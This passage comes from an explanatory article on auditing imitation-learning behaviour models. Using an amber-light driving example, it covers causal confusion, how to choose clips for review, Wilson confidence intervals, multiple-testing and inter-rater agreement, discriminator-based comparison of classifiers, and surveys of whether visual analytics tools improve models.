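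With CIVIL, the teacher attaches small markers to the important objects and describes the task aloud. The software hides the rest of the image while the robot learns which features to use. A second network learns to find the same features in complete images, so the robot doesn't need the markers or descriptions afterwards.

Ten people had five minutes to teach a robot with CIVIL and five minutes with ordinary behaviour cloning. They gave about nine demonstrations with CIVIL and 11 with behaviour cloning. The robot then succeeded in placing a cup under a coffee machine more than 77% of the time with CIVIL and about 40% with behaviour cloning. The test covered only nine arrangements, each repeated with three trained models, and eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before. CIVIL also assumes that the teacher correctly identifies what matters. A driving instructor may be less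 sure what guides other drivers than a teacher is about what guided their own demonstration.

No general solution to causal confusion has emerged. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) report that each known form has needed its own fix or burdensome questioning of the demonstrator during training. They call causal confusion a "standing hazard" of imitation learning, and note that some researchers instead blame the change in situations when a model acts on its own predictions. Their own fix applies to a module that learns to correct a robot's movements. They stopped giving the module the original movement as an input, because the module could use it to cancel that movement and try to learn the whole task from scratch.

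### Why agreement doesn't show that a decision was good

Suppose another driver faces the same amber light and stops. The observed action now matches the prediction, but that doesn't show that stopping was wise. *Predicting Driver Behavior during the Yellow Interval Using Video Surveillance* explains that either choice can be wrong. A driver who stops abruptly may cause a rear-end crash, while one who continues from too far away may run a red light and hit a car crossing the junction. If most drivers make the same mistake, an accurate model will predict it.

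Nor does agreement show that the model works properly, since the faulty copy that ignored the lead car agreed with the original driver.

An instructor should be equally careful not to judge a disagreement to be a good decision just because the driver had information the model lacked. That information may not have changed the best action. Suppose braking is better unless the chance of being hit from behind is above 10%. If a glance in the mirror raises the driver's estimate from 1% to 5%, the driver has learned something but should still brake.

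Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, measured this difference with a chest X-ray model and five radiologists. The radiologists' readings improved the predictions considerably. When correctly treating a sick patient and correctly leaving a healthy one untreated had equal value, readings that improved the predictions more also tended to be more useful for decisions. The researchers then made correctly leaving a healthy patient untreated worth five times as much. Among the tenth of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, the radiologist's reading no longer changed the best decision in 97.4% of cases on average.

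## What do the inspected cases show about the model as a whole?

After watching a few dozen clips, an instructor may know how the amber-light model can go wrong but not how often it does. How the instructor chose the clips determines whether they can be used to estimate that frequency.

Suppose a month of recordings contains 1,000 amber-light approaches, 300 of them disagreements. The model gives "stop" a probability of 0.70 every time, so surprisal can't rank the disagreements. The instructor instead watches the 20 in which the car came closest to hitting something. In 15 of them, another vehicle was hiding the lead car's brake lights from the driver. The share among all 300 disagreements could be much lower, because drivers who can't see the brake lights are probably more likely to have a near miss, and ranking by danger moves those clips to the top.

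Financial auditors face the same problem when they pick out large or unusual transactions. Ang (2013), in *Audit Sampling*, warns that auditors can't project results from those transactions onto the whole population. The AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, reserves the term "audit sampling" for methods that give every item a chance of selection.

People can also misread a selection of errors. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. For each group, the students described the kind of picture that seemed to cause the failures. The researchers then tested each description on new images that matched it, and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below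 its usual accuracy for that object.

Johnson and colleagues could test 136 of the descriptions, and 51% of those were correct. Descriptions that fitted more of the displayed photographs were no more likely to be correct. The team suspects this is because the grouping software looks for errors. For example, it might collect the failures among snowy scenes and leave out the successes, so snow seems to be the problem when it isn't.

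The results also show that random errors aren't always the best source of ideas about a model's faults. When students saw randomly chosen errors, 35% of their descriptions were correct, compared with 49% and 73% with two grouping methods. Only the 73% differed significantly from the 35%. It therefore makes sense to look for possible faults in selected cases, then check how often they occur in random ones.

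### Choosing which clips to watch

An audit that covers only disagreements misses every case where the model is right for a bad reason, such as when the faulty copy that ignored the lead car correctly predicted "continue". It would also miss most of the evidence that a model predicts "stop" at a certain junction regardless of traffic.

A better plan combines three groups of clips.

| Clips | How the analyst chooses them | Number | Purpose |
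|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | At random from the 300 | 40 | Estimate how common a pattern is among disagreements |
| Agreements | At random from the 700 | 40 | Provide a comparison and look for bad reasons |
| Extreme cases | The 20 nearest to a collision | 20 | Find rare but serious faults |

The analyst should shuffle the clips and hide which group each belongs to. If a randomly sampled clip is also extreme, it still counts towards the random sample, because removing it would make that sample unrepresentative.

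When the model and the driver agree, a replay doesn't reveal whether the model's prediction had a bad basis. The instructor should write down which inputs ought to matter, and the analyst can then change them and rerun the model. If the probability of "stop" stays the same when the analyst changes the traffic, but shifts when the analyst changes the junction's location, the model has probably learned to associate that junction with stopping.

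### What 12 clips out of 40 show

If 12 of the 40 randomly chosen disagreements involve a hidden lead car, the best estimate is that 30% of all the disagreements do. Another 40 clips would probably give a slightly different figure, and a 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the analyst repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share.

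For a sample this small, the Wilson interval is a good choice. Its limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share in the sample, n is the number of clips and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.30 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 18% to 45%, or from 54 to 136 of the 300 disagreements. With four times as many clips and the same share, it would run from about 23% to 38%.

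The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 16% to 44% here, but it can fail badly with small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it on simulated results of language-model evaluations, which are also yes-or-no outcomes. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no data.

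The familiar formula performs worst when the sample contains no examples of a pattern. If none of the 40 clips had shown a hidden lead car, it would give an interval from 0% to 0%. But a rate of up to about 7%, or about 21 of the 300 disagreements, would still be compatible with the sample, because 40 random clips would miss a pattern that common about 5% of the time.

These calculations assume that the clips are independent. If the 40 clips came from only ten drivers, some of whom often follow large vehicles, they would provide less information than clips from 40 different drivers. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such clusters also fails in small samples, and they favour a Bayesian model that includes the clusters. A simpler precaution is to draw at most one clip per driver, if there are enough drivers.

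The 30% is also not the rate of a fault. Some of those drivers would have continued even with a clear view, and hidden lead cars might be just as common when drivers stop. The random agreements provide the comparison. Suppose 3 of those 40 clips, or 7.5%, show a hidden lead car. Scaling both samples up gives these estimates for the whole month:

| | Disagreements | Agreements | Share that are disagreements |
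|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car hidden | 90 | 52 | 63% |
| Lead car not hidden | 210 | 648 | 24% |
| All approaches | 300 | 700 | 30% |

About 14% of all approaches therefore involve a hidden lead car. Pooling the two samples would overstate this as 19% (15 of 80), because disagreements make up half of the clips but only 30% of the approaches. The 63% is a rough estimate, since it depends on 15 clips. But if hidden lead cars were equally common in both groups, a difference as large as 12 against 3 would occur only about 2% of the time.

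### Seeing patterns that aren't there

That 2% is weaker evidence if the instructor looked for many patterns and reported only the best one. Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, calculate that if each test has a 5% chance of a false discovery, ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. If the hidden lead car was one of ten patterns the instructor considered, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the 2% result no longer passes.

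The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to a famous example of this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the photographs because a standard analysis tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

The paper warns that feature attribution and other methods can also produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. It recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network for comparison. In an audit, the analyst could mix in some feature-importance views from a randomised copy of the behaviour model. If the instructor finds equally convincing explanations in the randomised views, the explanations of the real model deserve little confidence.

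Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what we already believe, makes false patterns harder to discard. An instructor who suspects hidden lead cars may judge a half-visible brake light to be hidden when the driver continued and visible when the driver stopped. Before watching, the instructor should therefore write down what counts as "hidden", how common they expect it to be in each group, and what result would count against the idea.

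Koonchanok and colleagues tested a related precaution in an online experiment, asking some participants to draw the relationship they expected before they looked at scatterplots. Some of the plots gave a false impression of the relationship behind the data. Participants who drew their expectations first made 21% more correct inferences and 12% fewer false discoveries than those who didn't. The questions drew on common knowledge, such as whether programmers with higher incomes have less free time, so the benefit could differ for experts examining a model.

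In a second experiment, highlighting how the data conflicted with participants' expectations gave no significant further benefit. Johnson and colleagues suggest retrieving new examples that contradict a person's hypothesis. This might work better, but they didn't test it.

Experts can also disagree about what they see. In Johnson and colleagues' study, three students saw each group of photographs. For the groups produced by the two grouping methods, all three described the same problem only 25% of the time, and all three gave different descriptions 30% of the time. An audit with a single expert would not reveal these differences.

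Two instructors should therefore rate the clips separately before discussing them. Suppose both say the lead car was hidden in 10 of the 40 disagreements and visible in 26, and each says it was hidden in 2 clips where the other says it was visible. They agree on 90% of the clips. But each used the label "hidden" for 30% of the clips, so they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

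κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Percentage agreement can look high just because most clips belong to one category. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.21% agreement between pairs of researchers who independently classified 41 papers. That figure combines 24 categories, some of which may have been much easier to agree on than others.

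Even with these precautions, the analyst should test a pattern on fresh clips, preferably from another month, rather than on the clips that suggested it. The test should cover only the hidden lead car. The ordinary 5% threshold is then appropriate because the instructor chose that pattern in advance.

### Training a second model on the disagreements

Instead of relying on people to notice patterns, an analyst can train another model to find them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-From-Disagreement*, developed such a method at the payment company Visa for comparing two classifiers, A and B. It has six steps:

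1. Both classifiers score every case.
2. The analyst chooses a cutoff, such as the top 15% of scores, and the software selects the cases above it for each classifier.
3. The software sets aside the cases that both classifiers selected and keeps those that only one did.
4. It uses the true labels to separate correct selections from false alarms.
5. For each of these two sets, it trains a model called a discriminator to tell the cases selected only by A from those selected only by B.
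6. It calculates SHAP values for the discriminator, to show which features separate the two kinds of case.

People who know the data propose the discriminator's inputs, called "meta-features". The original classifiers need not have used these features, so the method works even when the analyst doesn't know how those classifiers were built.

In one example, two classifiers used card transactions to judge whether a merchant was a restaurant. One was based on decision trees and the other was a recurrent neural network, which processes events in sequence. The data covered about 3.8 million merchants, with 70 meta-features. The neural network was better at recognising restaurants with transactions on many days, while the tree-based classifier was better at recognising less active ones, a difference that overall accuracy scores would not have shown.

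The method sets aside the cases that both classifiers selected, so it can't reveal a fault they share. It also yields nothing if one classifier selects every case the other does. Its explanations depend on SHAP and describe the discriminator rather than the original classifiers. Eight machine learning experts took part in the case studies, but four were co-authors.

The method could be adapted to compare a behaviour model with an observed agent, although Wang and colleagues didn't test this. The observed action would replace classifier B and also serve as the true label, so the fourth step would be unnecessary. At the amber light, where the model always predicts "stop", the discriminator would learn to separate the 300 disagreements from the 700 agreements. Its meta-features could include a hidden lead car, a van close behind and a wet road.

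A driver is less consistent than a classifier, which always gives the same output for the same input. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared classifiers that predict whether people will click on an advertisement. Two almost identical records could have different outcomes, because people's clicks are partly random. As a result, the discriminators for correct selections and false alarms showed similar patterns, which made it harder to tell when one classifier was better.

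The adaptation is therefore likely to give a much weaker result than the advertising example, where Wang and colleagues' discriminators reached an AUC above 0.99. With the estimates in the table above, a discriminator that used only the hidden lead car would reach an AUC of about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance, even though the pattern is strong.

Most behaviour models give different probabilities in different situations. Even if such a model is calibrated, its predictions will fail more often at 0.55 than at 0.95, and the discriminator could learn only this difference. The analyst should therefore give the discriminator the model's own probability as an input and check whether adding the meta-features predicts failures better than the probability alone. If it does, the recordings contain information that the model lacks or uses badly.

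### From a finding to a correction

If the hidden lead car also predicts disagreements in fresh data, the developer can try to correct the model. If the model lacks information about the driver's view, the developer can add an input, calculated from the vehicles' positions, that indicates whether another vehicle blocks that view. If the log recorded the wrong action, someone needs to relabel the clips.

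Relabelling only the disagreements would be a mistake, because every correction would move the data towards the model's predictions, while errors that match those predictions would remain. The instructor should also check a random sample of agreements without seeing the model's predictions. Xing and colleagues note that showing predictions could bias labellers, though hiding them could waste effort on easy cases.

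After changing the inputs or labels, the developer retrains the model and tests the old and new versions on the same new recordings. In the amber-light example, a model with an input for whether the lead car is hidden should give "stop" a probability of about 0.37 when the car is hidden and 0.76 when it isn't. It would predict "continue" in the first case and "stop" in the second.

| | Old model | Model with the new input |
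|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with a hidden lead car | 90 | 52 |
| Other disagreements | 210 | 210 |
| Total per 1,000 approaches | 300 | 262 |
| Average surprisal | 0.61 nats | 0.57 nats |

Even if the diagnosis is correct, fixing the problem would remove only 38 of the 300 disagreements, because most of the others are ordinary variation. In a retest on another 1,000 approaches, chance would typically change that reduction by about 12, so the retest should be able to detect the improvement. The developer should also check the approaches that the old model predicted correctly, because retraining can introduce new errors.

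### Do these tools lead to better models?

Many visual tools never reach the stage of correcting a model. Xing and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on visualisation for machine learning presented at the IEEE VIS conference between 2016 and 2025.

| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Action taken within the tool | 60.3% |
| Action taken outside the tool, such as in program code | 12.5% |
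| Action only envisaged | 12.0% |
| No action | 15.2% |

Of the systems, 27.2% had no action on the model, or only an envisaged one. The share with actions inside the tool has grown over the decade, to roughly 65% or more in papers since 2022.

The survey also covers 118 systems for steering a model's development. Of these, 39 let users adjust the model's settings, 28 let them change its features, 25 let them select training examples and 20 let them edit data. While 95 of the systems displayed evaluation results, only 33 displayed information about preparing the data. A user may therefore see that a model fails without seeing the mislabelled recordings that caused the failure.

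Xing and colleagues consider their survey "unequivocal evidence" of the benefits of visual analytics. Its counts don't support such a strong conclusion, because they record whether a paper reported an action, not whether the action improved the model.

In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) looked for evidence of improvement in an earlier sample of 52 papers. Twenty-seven described an action that someone actually took, but in 12 of these the researchers took it, not an expert using the tool. Only 19 papers described or measured the effect on the model or its development. The two surveys used different selection criteria, so the difference between their figures doesn't show how much the field has changed.

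Subramonyam and Hullman mainly criticise researchers for drawing general conclusions from a few successful examples. A case where an expert finds and corrects a fault proves that a tool can help. To show that it helps on average, researchers would need many more cases and a comparison with experts working without it. In the papers they reviewed, researchers often used well-known datasets and had the same few experts help design the tool and then evaluate it. Only five papers included both machine learning experts and domain experts in the studies that shaped the design.

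An expert's explanation of a fault may also fit only the data in which they found it, so Subramonyam and Hullman say that general claims about a model need testing under new conditions. They recommend reporting performance before and after each change, users' failures and confusion, and the time and effort it took to find the examples presented. If a team needed weeks to find one useful disagreement, an instructor with only an afternoon shouldn't expect to find one.
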